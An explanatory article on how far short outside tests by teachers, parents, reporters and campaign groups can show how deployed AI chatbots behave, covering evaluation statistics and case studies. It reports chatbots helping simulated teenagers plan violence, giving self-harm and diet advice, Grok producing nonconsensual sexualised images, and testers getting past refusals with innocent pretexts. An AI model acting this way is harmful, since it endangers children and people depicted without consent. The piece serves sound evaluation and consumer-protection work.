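# Can short lay spot-checks reveal how a deployed AI product behaves?

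## What is a lay spot-check, and what could it show?

A lay spot-check is a short test in which someone outside an AI company, without special access or training, tries one of its products through the ordinary app or website to learn how it behaves. Most of the products checked are chatbots, in which the user types a question and a large language model (a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text) writes the reply. Parents, teachers, reporters and consumer groups run such checks and often act on what they see. For example, a school might allow or ban a tool, or a newspaper might print a warning.

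Suppose a mathematics teacher is deciding whether a class of thirteen-year-olds may use an AI homework assistant. Its maker promises hints and guiding questions instead of finished answers. One evening the teacher opens it in a browser and types ten questions: seven equations from next week's worksheet, a word problem with a number missing, and two attempts to get round the tutoring (one reads "just give me the answer, it's due in five minutes"). The teacher spends a quarter of an hour reading the replies before deciding.

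Official advice recommends something close to a lay spot-check. The British Council's *Checklist for teachers* (2026) recommends that teachers test a tool themselves before classroom use, with a made-up learner name and "a few unusual or sensitive prompts", and record anything unexpected. It does not specify how many prompts are enough, or what it would mean if nothing unexpected turned up.

Ten typed questions can help test an AI tool, but the decision to use it also depends on things they hardly address. Demszky, Mah and Higgins (2026), in *Practitioner Voices Summit*, describe a two-day meeting at which 61 US mathematics educators drew up their own criteria for AI classroom tools. They point out that assigning a homework helper means weighing what the tool can do together with how much pupils should struggle on their own, who asks for help in that class, what the school district permits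 and which pupils can access the tool from home.

### How short, and how lay?

Informal spot-checks are close to what AI practitioners call vibe-testing. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) defines this as evaluation by direct interaction, in which people adapt both the questions they ask and the standards they use to judge the replies. Of the 51 volunteers in its survey, 82% had done it, but only 6% were non-technical users, so the figure is weak evidence about parents or teachers. The definition still fits the teacher well, since both the worksheet and the idea of a good hint are the teacher's own. A colleague reading the same ten replies might judge them differently.

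Campaign groups work on a larger scale. For *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) set up three ChatGPT accounts for invented 13-year-olds, entered 20 prompts from each, and kept the conversations going for up to two hours. This still counts as a spot-check, because anyone with a free afternoon and a script could do it. The group then repeated each test 20 times through the API, the access route for programmers, for a total of 1,200 responses. This second stage falls outside the term as used here, because it needed a tool that ordinary users don't use.

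The boundary is a workable convention. A check is short if one person or a small group could type the prompts and read the replies by hand within a few days, which limits it to about several hundred prompts. It is lay if the result does not depend on anything an ordinary user lacks, such as programming skills, trained graders or the company's cooperation. The tester's profession does not matter. A software engineer who types ten questions into the app has run a lay check, because the check does not use the engineer's training.

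An audit in which trained evaluators follow a stated method, often with privileged access, is not a lay spot-check. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) observe in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* that most forms of algorithm audit need someone with technical expertise to start, conduct or direct them. They contrast these with "everyday" audits, in which users come across a problem during normal use and investigate it, often together. Everyday audits are lay, but they start by chance, whereas the teacher sets out to test the product. Organisations such as Common Sense Media, which publishes risk ratings of named AI products for families, also fall outside the definition because they run a standing programme of reviews.

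### What replies when the teacher types a question

The teacher is testing a product with several layers, including the AI model. A single worksheet question passes through most of these layers before the teacher gets a reply.

The account used for a spot-check determines the subscription, the settings and, increasingly, the user's presumed age. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a scheme that automatically gives a version with stronger protections to people who say they are 13 to 17 or whom the company's system estimates to be under 18. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*, the estimate draws on how a person uses the service, and adults whom the system misclassifies can verify their age to leave the teen version. Other people may also control some settings. OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT* explains that a parent can schedule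 hours when study mode, a tutoring feature, switches on for a linked teenager's new chats, and that some school administrators can require it.

Then the product selects a model, a step known as routing. On business and school accounts, OpenAI's "Auto" setting switches between a model that answers right away and one that spends longer reasoning. Routing can also depend on the subject. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, on a system then being tested that could send individual messages to a different model when the conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics.

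Before the teacher's words, the company gives the chosen model a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user normally does not see. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps begin every conversation with one. Anthropic publishes one version for its current models but does not publish others, including those for chats with web search. Such instructions can account for most of the difference between a tutor and a general chatbot. At its launch, study mode consisted of custom instructions that OpenAI had written with teachers and other specialists and added to its ordinary models. In *Introducing study mode* (2025), OpenAI accepted "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations" so that it could revise the feature quickly. Memory may add notes from the user's earlier chats. The model may use tools such as web search, and filters may block a request or suppress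 part of a reply.

Different parties control these layers. A small educational firm may have built the homework assistant on a model rented from a larger company, while the teacher controls a few preferences. Neumann and Singh (2026) stress in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each party usually sees only the parts it manages. They borrow the image of a blended soup, where a diner can tell that something tastes off but can't pick out the ingredient, and the fault may lie in the combination.

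Suppose the assistant answers the teacher's seventh question with a complete worked solution. The hidden instructions may be too weak, routing may have sent that message to another model, or the assistant's memory may include that this user, a teacher, often asks for answer keys. The transcript would look the same in each case, so a spot-check can show that the assistant gave the solution but is a poor way to find out why.

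The teacher is right to test the homework assistant as a whole system. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) argues for this kind of evaluation on the ground that tests of a bare model are less and less representative of what happens once instructions and tools are added. The paper is about measuring general abilities, but the same reasoning applies to a homework assistant. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) says evaluators should separate claims about a model from claims about a system, and should list the tools, memory and prompts used. The teacher's result is about the system, for one account with its settings on one evening.

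Researchers more often work through the API. A program sends text to a named model and gets text back, so one person can put thousands of questions in a day. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) calls what the API offers "models" and what the app or website (the interface) offers "systems". It reports that an API request includes no tools unless the programmer asks for them, and that the programmer can set options that the app fixes in advance. Outsiders cannot confirm exactly which version of a model has answered through either route. The app can also change while the API stays the same, as happened when OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. API testing therefore gives researchers more volume and control, but the results may differ from what pupils will see in the app.

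### Five claims from the same ten questions

Each time the teacher asks the same question counts as one run, and the teacher has ten runs. Whether they are enough evidence depends on what the teacher wants to claim.

If the seventh reply did contain a finished solution, the teacher can say that the assistant *can* hand over finished solutions. This is an existence claim, so one genuine example proves it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, expresses the strength of such evidence as a ratio, comparing the hypothesis that a product is capable of the unwanted output with the hypothesis that no way of asking would ever produce it. If the test procedure reports a false failure with probability ε, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds in favour of "capable" by 1/ε. A teacher with a one-in-fifty chance of misreading the screen or confusing two chats would multiply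 them by fifty. The other nine replies being fine does not change this.

"It gives the answer away one time in ten" is a frequency claim, which is far more ambitious. It gives a failure rate, the share of runs in which the product does the unwanted thing, and implies that the rate will hold in ordinary use, the real conversations the class will have. As Kaur notes, a harm rate depends on more than the model. It also depends on how the tester asks, what they count as a failure, and how they choose the runs. Two of the teacher's ten questions were deliberate attempts to break the tutoring, but pupils might try that in half their chats or almost never. Someone also has to decide whether a reply that works through every line of the equation except the last counts as giving the answer away.

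Now suppose all ten replies were good. Concluding that the assistant does not give answers away would be an absence claim, covering every question that any pupil will type, from any account, for as long as the class uses the tool. Ten runs test very little of that. A product that never fails would produce ten clean replies, but so, very probably, would one that rarely fails, and even one that fails one time in ten would get through ten independent runs clean about a third of the time. In Kaur's terms, the ratio for a clean result stays close to 1 when failures are rare, so the result barely changes the odds. Kaur does not conclude that clean results are worthless. They count against common failures, and the teacher may fairly infer that this assistant does not give a solution nearly every time someone asks.

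For some products, no test is needed to show that a behavior can happen. OpenAI says on its help page for study mode that the feature may sometimes give a direct answer. A teacher checking that product already knows this can happen and wants to know how often, but ten questions are weak evidence of frequency.

A comparison between products combines two frequency claims. If a rival assistant gets the same ten questions and hands over no solutions, the teacher has one failure against none, and that difference might disappear or reverse if the test were repeated another evening. Even a large difference means little unless the questions, the accounts and the standard of judgement were alike. A claim about change over time, such as "it has got worse since September", has the same weaknesses because it compares a product with its own past. It also requires the teacher to have kept the earlier questions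 and replies.

Kaur gives three requirements for inferring from a test how a product will behave in deployment. There must be enough runs to tell a pattern from luck, the test questions must resemble those that users will ask, and a pass must reflect a general disposition rather than success on those particular items. The teacher's check clearly has too few runs. Its questions may be more realistic than those in many professional tests because they come from the worksheet the pupils will use, although a teacher does not type like a thirteen-year-old. The ten replies don't show whether good behaviour on seven equations extends to fractions or geometry.

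### Two ways to be wrong

False reassurance occurs when a tester concludes that a product is fine, but in ordinary use it does the unwanted thing often enough to matter. This usually happens because the tester sees a few clean runs and infers that the behavior is absent. A false alarm occurs when the tester concludes that the product misbehaves often enough to matter, but it does not. The transcript behind a false alarm can be genuine. The error tends to come afterwards, when the tester assumes that what the product did in the test is what it generally does.

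False reassurance and false alarms harm different people. After false reassurance, pupils copy solutions they do not understand, and their parents may find out only from an exam result. The teacher is affected later, if at all. After a false alarm, the class loses a tool that might have helped, and pupils with nobody at home to explain algebra probably lose the most. The company also loses business, and people may take the next warning from the group that raised the alarm less seriously, even if it is right.

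A false alarm is also more likely to be discovered than false reassurance. A company facing a damaging headline has a strong reason to examine the test and publish its objections. Nobody has a comparable reason to re-examine a favourable result, so false reassurance can last until a pupil or parent complains. How much this matters depends on how closely someone watches the product after the check. A teacher who reads the homework every week can notice the problem and withdraw the assistant. A parent whose child talks to a chatbot alone at night is much less likely to notice, and so has more reason to worry that a clean result was luck.

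## What have short outside tests of AI products found, and did the findings hold up?

Since 2025, the short tests of AI products that made the news have mostly concerned chatbots and children, and nearly all reported something alarming. Such a finding can gain support later if the company fixes the fault, another tester sees it too, a regulator collects its own evidence, or the harm turns up among real users. These kinds of support carry different weight. By fixing a fault, a company concedes that the product could misbehave, but not that it did so as often as the testers reported.

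### Ten chatbots and a would-be attacker

In November and December 2025, researchers from CCDH and the broadcaster CNN tested ten chatbots by posing as 13-year-old boys who seemed to be planning violence. The chatbots included ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Meta AI and Snapchat's My AI, and the results were published in March 2026 as *Killer Apps*. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the 18 scenarios included school shootings, political assassinations and bombings of synagogues. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* reports that every conversation opened with two messages hinting at a violent motive, followed by two asking for practical help, such as a map of a school or a place to buy a gun. The researchers used US and European accounts and ran each combination twice, which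 gave 720 replies, or 72 for each chatbot.

On average, the chatbots gave usable help in about 75% of replies and discouraged violence in 12%. The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports that Perplexity helped every time, Meta AI in 97% of replies and ChatGPT in 61%. CCDH wrote in its summary, which appears in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, that only Claude and My AI "consistently refused" to assist. "Consistently" overstates Claude's result, since it declined 49 of its 72 requests, or about two-thirds. The gap between Perplexity and Claude is too large to attribute to chance, even though the 72 replies come from only 18 scenarios, but smaller gaps between products are less reliable.

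Futurism reported that CNN and CCDH found Character.AI the worst of the ten products tested. It encouraged violence outright in seven replies. The platform hosts thousands of chatbot characters, but the testers talked to only one, based on an anime hero. Their transcripts prove that this character could encourage violence but are weak evidence about the others.

Meta said it "took immediate steps to fix the issue identified", and Microsoft also reported a fix. Google replied that the researchers had tested an older model that no longer powered Gemini. OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading", and said it had since updated its model to detect and refuse more requests of this kind. Character.AI pointed to its disclaimers. In the replies the press reported, none of these companies disputed that the chatbots had written the published answers.

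Newer models aren't always safer, which weakens Google's defence. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had improved and almost never complied on extreme topics, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request in the evaluation. This doesn't refute Google, because persuasion is a different task from planning an attack. But it does mean that releasing a new model isn't evidence that a problem has been fixed until someone repeats the test.

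Some real attackers have used chatbots. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* describes a man who consulted ChatGPT before an explosion in Las Vegas in January 2025, and a 16-year-old in Finland who spent months refining a plan with a chatbot before stabbing three classmates. The family of a child wounded in a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 has sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT assisted the attacker. These cases make the scenarios more plausible, but they can't confirm the 75% figure, because nobody knows how many people with violent plans asked a chatbot for help and were refused.

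The closest thing to a replication is a test by Tech Against Terrorism, whose specialists put almost 2,500 prompts to 27 models. About a third of the responses gave usable help beyond what a web search easily turns up, and 57% were full refusals. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* explains that each prompt was a single question with no follow-up or second attempt, which made the test close to the easiest a model could face. A third is far below CCDH's three-quarters, but the two groups counted different things, so neither rate can be used to correct the other. A map of a school, for example, might well count as help for CCDH but not for Tech Against Terrorism, since anyone can look one up. Both tests support the claim that many leading models can help a would-be attacker.

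### ChatGPT and the simulated thirteen-year-olds

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) has tested ChatGPT several times, most recently under a new name, the Center for Countering Digital Harm. It still used the old name in a release that Newsroom America listed on 6 October 2026, but was using the new one by 23 November.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025) contains two sets of evidence that readers easily confuse. One is a set of screen recordings from accounts created for three invented teenagers, all on the free plan with nearly every setting left at its default. The researchers entered prepared prompts, followed up some of the chatbot's suggestions, and gave an innocent-sounding reason for asking when it refused. Within two minutes of registering, one teenager received harmful advice on self-harm and another on alcohol. The third received a dangerously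 restrictive diet after 20 minutes. Later replies included farewell letters for a suicidal child.

The headline number came from the other part of the test, in which researchers repeated the prompts through the API and labelled 638 of the 1,200 responses (53%) as harmful. This figure describes the underlying GPT-4o model, not what a registered 13-year-old would have seen in the app. It also applies only to questions the researchers wrote to touch on known dangers. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, made this clear in the introduction by referring to "harmful prompts", but people retelling the result tend to leave it out. MarketBeat, for instance, wrote that researchers had classified "more than half of ChatGPT's responses as dangerous", which a hurried parent could take to mean half of everything ChatGPT writes.

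OpenAI did not directly address the findings but said it was working on ChatGPT's ability to recognise emotional distress. Common Sense Media then rated ChatGPT only a "moderate risk" for teenagers, with enough safeguards to make it safer than chatbots built to play characters or romantic partners, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. The verdicts these two groups concerned with child safety reached that summer are compatible, because CCDH showed what ChatGPT could do when an account pressed it on three dangerous subjects, whereas Common Sense Media compared it with other products.

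On 16 September 2025, after OpenAI had released GPT-5, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) returned to the question in *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Researchers posed as a 13-year-old in Dublin and held two conversations, one about suicide and self-harm and one about eating disorders. GPT-5 also gave harmful answers, in some cases after the researchers said that the material was for a presentation. They sent the 20 worst answers to OpenAI through its European reporting form and received one reply within two weeks. The test shows that the fault persisted after the change of model, but not how often GPT-5 gives harmful answers, because the researchers deliberately chose the worst ones. Two months later Common Sense Media (2025), working with a Stanford laboratory, reported that ChatGPT and three rivals often failed to recognise teenagers' mental health conditions.

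OpenAI added parental controls, then age estimation and, in August 2026, the teen version. CCDH's next report, *Safety Not Found*, tested whether these measures worked as promised. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), which summarises CCDH's press release, 41% of responses to simulated children were harmful. The share rose to 82% when CCDH used simple ways of getting round refusals. CCDH also said that ChatGPT almost never notified parents when a child appeared to be in crisis.

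The published figures, 53% in 2025 and 41% or 82% in 2026, don't show whether ChatGPT got better or worse. The 53% came from GPT-4o through the API. At least part of the later test must have run in the app, which had new safeguards, because parental notifications exist only there. The press summary doesn't give the prompts or the number of runs, and it reports separate rates without and with the bypasses (41% and 82%), a split that the 53% lacks. A fair comparison would need the 2025 prompts, sent through the API and graded by the 2025 rules. The difference between 41% and 82% is more informative because both rates come from one study. If the questions were otherwise the same, the safeguards depended heavily on the user accepting the first refusal.

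Another organisation had already made a proper before-and-after comparison. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which Common Sense Media's research arm last updated on 7 October 2026, draws on more than 4,000 prompts. The testers ran a full set of prompts on ChatGPT in July and early August. When the teen version appeared on 18 August, they waited until their accounts had it, then ran the same prompts again on the same kinds of account. This professional assessment goes well beyond a lay spot-check, but it can be used to check the findings of one.

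Much of this agrees with CCDH's findings. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer young people to crisis help in more than one in four of the cases where it should have, and some protections had become worse. Others still worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The institute takes money from philanthropy and the AI industry, including makers of products it reviews, and says it keeps full editorial independence.

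The institute confirmed CCDH's finding on parental alerts, but only for new accounts. Its testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert came. Alerts did arrive for accounts with weeks of conversation about sensitive topics. The institute infers that the system responds more to an account's history than to the severity of a single message. If CCDH also used new accounts, the two groups saw the same behaviour, and "the alerts don't work" would be too broad a conclusion. A parent who tried the feature on a new account one evening and got no alert would be wrong to assume that the same would happen to a teenager who had confided in the app for months.

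On 17 November 2026 Oregon sued OpenAI for at least $2.035 billion, accusing it of misleading parents about ChatGPT's safety. Eight other states had sued in October. According to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026), Oregon's complaint describes the teen safeguards as easy to bypass and says that the product did not alert parents when young users asked about suicide or eating disorders. The lawsuit may rest partly on the outside tests, so it may not be independent confirmation of their findings. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026) refers to "multiple studies" without naming them, and CCDH says that *Fake Friend* is helping the state's case. A court has yet to rule on the allegations. If the case brings out OpenAI's internal records, those would be new evidence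 about what happens to real teenagers.

### Grok before and after an announced fix

The findings on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, have more outside support than most. Common Sense Media began testing Grok in November 2025, using teenage accounts in the mobile app, on the website and through Grok's account on the social network X. Its assessment, published in January 2026, concluded that Grok was among the worst chatbots it had reviewed. Grok was poor at identifying users under 18, its "Kids Mode" didn't reliably block unsuitable material, and it produced sexual and violent content for the test accounts.

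By then the public could see part of the problem without running a test, because X users had been asking Grok around the new year to undress people in photographs, and the results appeared on the site. Regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations that January. Newsroom America's *Kerry Washington-Produced Documentary Tells Story Behind CCDH's Fight for Digital Accountability* (2026) lists CCDH research that put the total at three million sexualised images, including 23,000 of children. CCDH estimated these numbers from a sample of images Grok had generated for X users. Such a count describes ordinary use directly, which a tester's own prompts cannot do. The article also reports that Virginia and Oregon sued the companies behind Grok in November 2026, and that both states' attorneys general cited CCDH's work.

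In mid-January 2026 X announced restrictions on such images, and Reuters checked whether they worked. Nine of its reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person in the picture had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the days after the announcement and 29 of 43 later that month. Rival chatbots declined the same or very similar requests. xAI answered questions about the findings only with its standard statement accusing the established press of lying.

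The Reuters test was small, cheap and easy for a lay group to copy, since each reporter could consent to the use of their own picture. It also tested a narrow claim. The company had said that it had restricted a behaviour, and dozens of new examples were enough to show that the restriction often failed. The numbers are less useful for judging progress between the two rounds. Compliance fell from 82% to 67%, but if nothing had changed, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

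### Talking toys and money advice

In 2025 the US consumer group PIRG added a few toys with built-in chatbots to its annual survey of dangerous toys, *Trouble in Toyland*, and its staff talked to them at length. The worst was Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy that ran on an OpenAI model. It told testers where to find dangerous household objects and, in longer conversations, discussed sexual subjects in detail. PIRG observed that the toys' safeguards tended to weaken over conversations of ten minutes to an hour, so a parent who tried the bear for two minutes in a shop could easily have missed the problem.

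Within days of the report, FoloToy suspended sales and promised a safety review, and OpenAI cut off the company's access to its models for breaking OpenAI's rules. This unusually quick reaction strongly suggests that both companies accepted the transcripts as genuine. The bear was back on sale before the end of November 2025. PIRG had tested too few toys to draw conclusions about AI toys in general, but its findings about this bear were enough to help a family decide whether to buy it.

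A test by Which?, the British consumer association, is in some respects easier to trust. In November 2025, Which? reported the results of putting 40 questions about money, law, health, consumer rights and travel to six AI tools. Its experts scored the 240 answers for accuracy, usefulness and other qualities. Perplexity came first with 71%, ChatGPT scored 64% and Meta AI came last with 55%. One question deliberately misstated the annual allowance for an ISA, a British tax-free savings account, as £25,000 instead of £20,000 and asked how to invest it. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot gave advice without correcting the figure, which could have led a saver to break the rules.

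Anyone can confirm that error without a regulator, because the government publishes the limit. Using questions with a known right answer also avoids most of the disagreement over what counts as harmful, which affects the CCDH percentages. The ranking is less reliable, because each tool answered only 40 questions, and a different set could easily have reversed the order of tools that were a few points apart. Which? needed experts to score the answers, so a lay group could reuse the questions more easily than it could reproduce the scoring.

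### Did GPT-4 get lazier in winter?

In late 2023, many ChatGPT users complained that GPT-4, then its most capable model, had become lazy. It would write half a program and tell the user to finish the rest. In December, OpenAI acknowledged the complaints and said it had not updated the model since 11 November. Without an update to explain the change, some users proposed that the model had learned from human writing that people slow down before the holidays and was doing the same. ChatGPT's hidden instructions included the current date, so the model did have information about the time of year.

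Rob Lynch, a software developer, tested the idea by sending one request through the API many times, telling the model in some runs that it was May and in others that it was December. The December replies were about 5% shorter on average, and in his analysis the difference was highly statistically significant. The result spread widely online. Ian Arawjo, a researcher who builds tools for testing prompts, then tried to reproduce it and found no significant effect.

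In January 2024 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4 Turbo that it said was meant to reduce cases of "laziness" in which the model doesn't complete a task, so the users who complained had noticed something real, at least some of the time. But nobody established that the season had anything to do with it. Even the difference Lynch originally found, a reply 5% shorter, would hardly explain a program that stopped halfway. Most of those complaining had no saved replies from the summer to compare, and once the seasonal theory was circulating, every abrupt answer in December looked like another case of it.

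### The tests nobody publishes

Apart from the winter theory, every test described so far found at least one real fault, and in most cases a company, a second tester or a public record backed some part of the finding. We can't infer much from this about how often short tests find real problems, because tests that find nothing rarely become public, a pattern researchers call publication bias. A newspaper won't run a story about a chatbot that behaved well for an afternoon, and a parent who is satisfied after trying a few questions just closes the app.

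Published reports can mislead even when each one is honest. Suppose that 200 teachers each try a homework assistant with ten questions, and that it wrongly hands over a finished solution in 1% of runs. About 19 of the teachers will see at least one failure. If those 19 post screenshots and the other 181 say nothing, a reader will find 19 separate reports of the fault and none of its absence. Together the reports confirm that the fault exists, but a reader who took them as a representative sample would greatly overestimate how often it occurs. That reader would also think every teacher who checked had found a problem, because the 181 who found none didn't report it.

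Selection also happens before and after the testing. Groups test where they expect trouble, so published reports mostly cover famous products, children, and violent or sexual material, and much less often whether a tutoring app explains fractions correctly. Headlines then usually feature the most shocking answers. Campaign groups also use their findings to raise money, and *Fake Friend* includes a request for donations from readers who appreciate it. This doesn't make the transcripts false, and companies that reply have a financial interest too. But the number of alarming reports about a product depends partly on how many people looked for problems.

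Comparisons of several products suffer less from this problem, because the testers publish the good results beside the bad. CCDH reported that Claude and My AI mostly refused, and Which? printed a score for every tool. A fixed set of questions also helps, as when the Youth AI Safety Institute recorded which of ChatGPT's protections had held. But the public sees the good results only because the study as a whole found something worth reporting. If all ten chatbots had refused to help the would-be attackers, CCDH and CNN might still have published, but probably to a much smaller audience.

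## How many times must a question be asked?

If the teacher types the seventh equation into the homework assistant again, the reply may be a hint instead of a finished solution. Chatbots can answer the same words differently from one minute to the next, even when nothing about the account or the product has changed, so each reply is one sample of the replies the product could have given. How many times a tester must ask depends on how rare the failure is and what the tester wants to claim about it.

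### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. The next probabilities depend on the token just picked, so an early pick can shape the rest of the reply. If the assistant's opening leads to a hint 80% of the time and a worked solution 20% of the time, two pupils who ask the same question may get very different help.

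A setting called temperature controls how random each pick is. In effect, the software raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At a temperature of 1, the split in the example stays at 80 to 20. At 0.5 it becomes about 94 to 6, and at 2 about 67 to 33. At 0 the software always picks the most probable token.

A model often gives different replies to the same question even at temperature 0, the setting that should make them identical. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, put each of 876 harmful requests to four small open models five times at this setting. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the same text all five times for 73% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 18%. The likely cause is rounding. The chips that run a model handle many requests together and may add up long lists of decimals in a different order each time,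 which can change the last digit of the total. When two tokens are almost tied, that is enough to change which one the model picks.

People who use a chatbot through its app usually can't set the temperature, and routing, memory and web search can make its replies vary further. Even if the teacher could set the temperature to 0, the test would be no better, because it would show only the most probable reply while the pupils would still get the whole range.

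### How often does the answer change?

Larsen examined how often the variation changes whether a model refuses a harmful request or helps with it. An AI judge labeled every reply as refusal, partial help or full help. On average, 7.8% of the requests got more than one label across their five runs at temperature 0, and 19.4% did at temperature 1.0. A request counts as unstable if even one of its five replies differs, so both figures are higher than the chance that any single reply is unusual.

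Some of these flips came from the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B had 81 unstable requests at temperature 0, and for at least nine of them the five replies were identical but the judge labelled them differently. A tired person grading replies is likely to do the same now and then.

Larsen also measured how often a single run of Llama 3.1 8B gives an unrepresentative result. Each request had 20 runs, five at each of four temperatures, and Larsen treated the most common label among the 20 as the correct one. One run picked at random matched that label 92.5% of the time, so a tester who asked once would misclassify about 7.5% of the requests. A single run matched 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 but only 90.3% at 1.0. With the temperatures pooled, ten runs matched 97.8% of the time, though this figure is somewhat inflated because those ten were half of the 20 runs used to determine the correct label.

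The 98% reliability figure for ten runs applies only to the model's *usual* behaviour. Suppose a model refuses a request 19 times out of 20. Ten runs will almost certainly give the right majority label, "refuses", but one user in 20 will get a harmful answer. A tester checking whether that answer ever appears would miss it in ten runs about 60% of the time.

The instability was also concentrated in certain subjects. Larsen called a request unstable overall if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies shared a label. By that measure, 89% of the requests involving copyright were unstable, where it is unclear whether complying does any harm, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. With these models, a parent testing a question about self-harm could rely more on one reply as a sign of the model's usual behavior than a reporter testing a request for song lyrics. But all four models are much smaller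 than those behind the best-known chatbots, and Larsen leaves open whether larger ones behave the same way.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models, including several of the strongest now available, on questions that are easy for people. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. The researchers ran every question six times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but their average fell to 86% when a model had to get all four versions right four times each.

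The best models can still be predictable despite this drop, because sixteen correct answers in a row is a severe standard. A model that independently got each answer right 97% of the time would meet it for only 61% of families. The real models did much better because their errors fell repeatedly on the same few questions. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries and had a 97.5% chance of being right four times running on the same question. With independent errors, the second figure would have been about 91%. So when this model got a question wrong, it nearly always got it wrong every time, and asking once would have been enough to find out. GPT-6 Luna, a weaker model, was far less consistent. In four tries, it would have given both right and wrong answers to about a quarter of the questions.

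The researchers had picked questions that at least one model in a trial group got wrong, so these percentages aren't error rates for everyday questions. They do show that two products with the same failure rate can need different testing. The tester has to find the right question if a fault appears every time someone asks it, but has to ask the same question repeatedly if the fault appears at random.

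Both kinds turned up in a longer test of chatbots. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports on ten weeks in which the British fact-checking charity asked leading AI models the same questions every day. Its staff assessed the repeated answers to 22 of the questions, on subjects from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. One of their five criteria was consistency, which they defined as giving materially the same answer over time and when the question is worded differently. They found clear failures of consistency in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

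Other weaknesses recurred. For example, several models presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied in all four nations. A reporter who asked once would probably have caught that error, but might have missed an answer that was wrong only on Sunday. Asking every day makes changes hard to interpret, though, because a different answer on Monday could be due to chance, a model update or a change in the facts.

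Individual results vary much more from run to run than averages do. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested models working as agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps). Only 79% of individual tests had the same verdict in all three runs, but the models' overall scores correlated almost perfectly between runs (0.98 or higher). A tester can therefore trust a total over many questions more than any single result, as long as the total measures what the tester wants to know, which it doesn't for a parent worried about a single dangerous reply.

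### What a clean result rules out

Suppose that a product fails with probability *p* each time someone asks, and that the runs are independent. One run comes out clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* runs all come out clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is what remains:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A tester who has seen only clean runs can use the same formula in reverse to find the highest failure rate that is still plausible. By convention, this is the rate at which all *n* runs would be clean just 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 26% for ten clean runs. If the homework assistant handed over finished solutions in a quarter of all replies, the teacher would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none in ten runs.

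For larger numbers of runs, the upper limit is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so the equation reduces to *np* ≈ 3. The rule gives 30% for ten runs, which is a little too high, and 3% for 100 runs, which is nearly exact.

| Runs | Highest plausible failure rate if all are clean | Chance of seeing a failure that occurs 1 time in 10 | Chance of seeing a failure that occurs 1 time in 100 |
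|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 65% | 10% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 96% | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 300 | 1.0% | over 99.9% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Ten clean runs cannot rule out failure rates below 26%, but that upper limit is not an estimate of the failure rate, which may well be zero. A single failure also leaves a wide range. If one of the teacher's ten replies gives the answer away, the usual 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%, so "one time in ten" is too precise a claim.

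The rule of three is most useful before the test, when the tester can choose an acceptable failure rate and divide three by it to get the number of runs needed. A teacher who would accept the assistant giving the answer away in 5% of replies needs 60 runs with no failures. That is an evening's work, or less if two colleagues share it.

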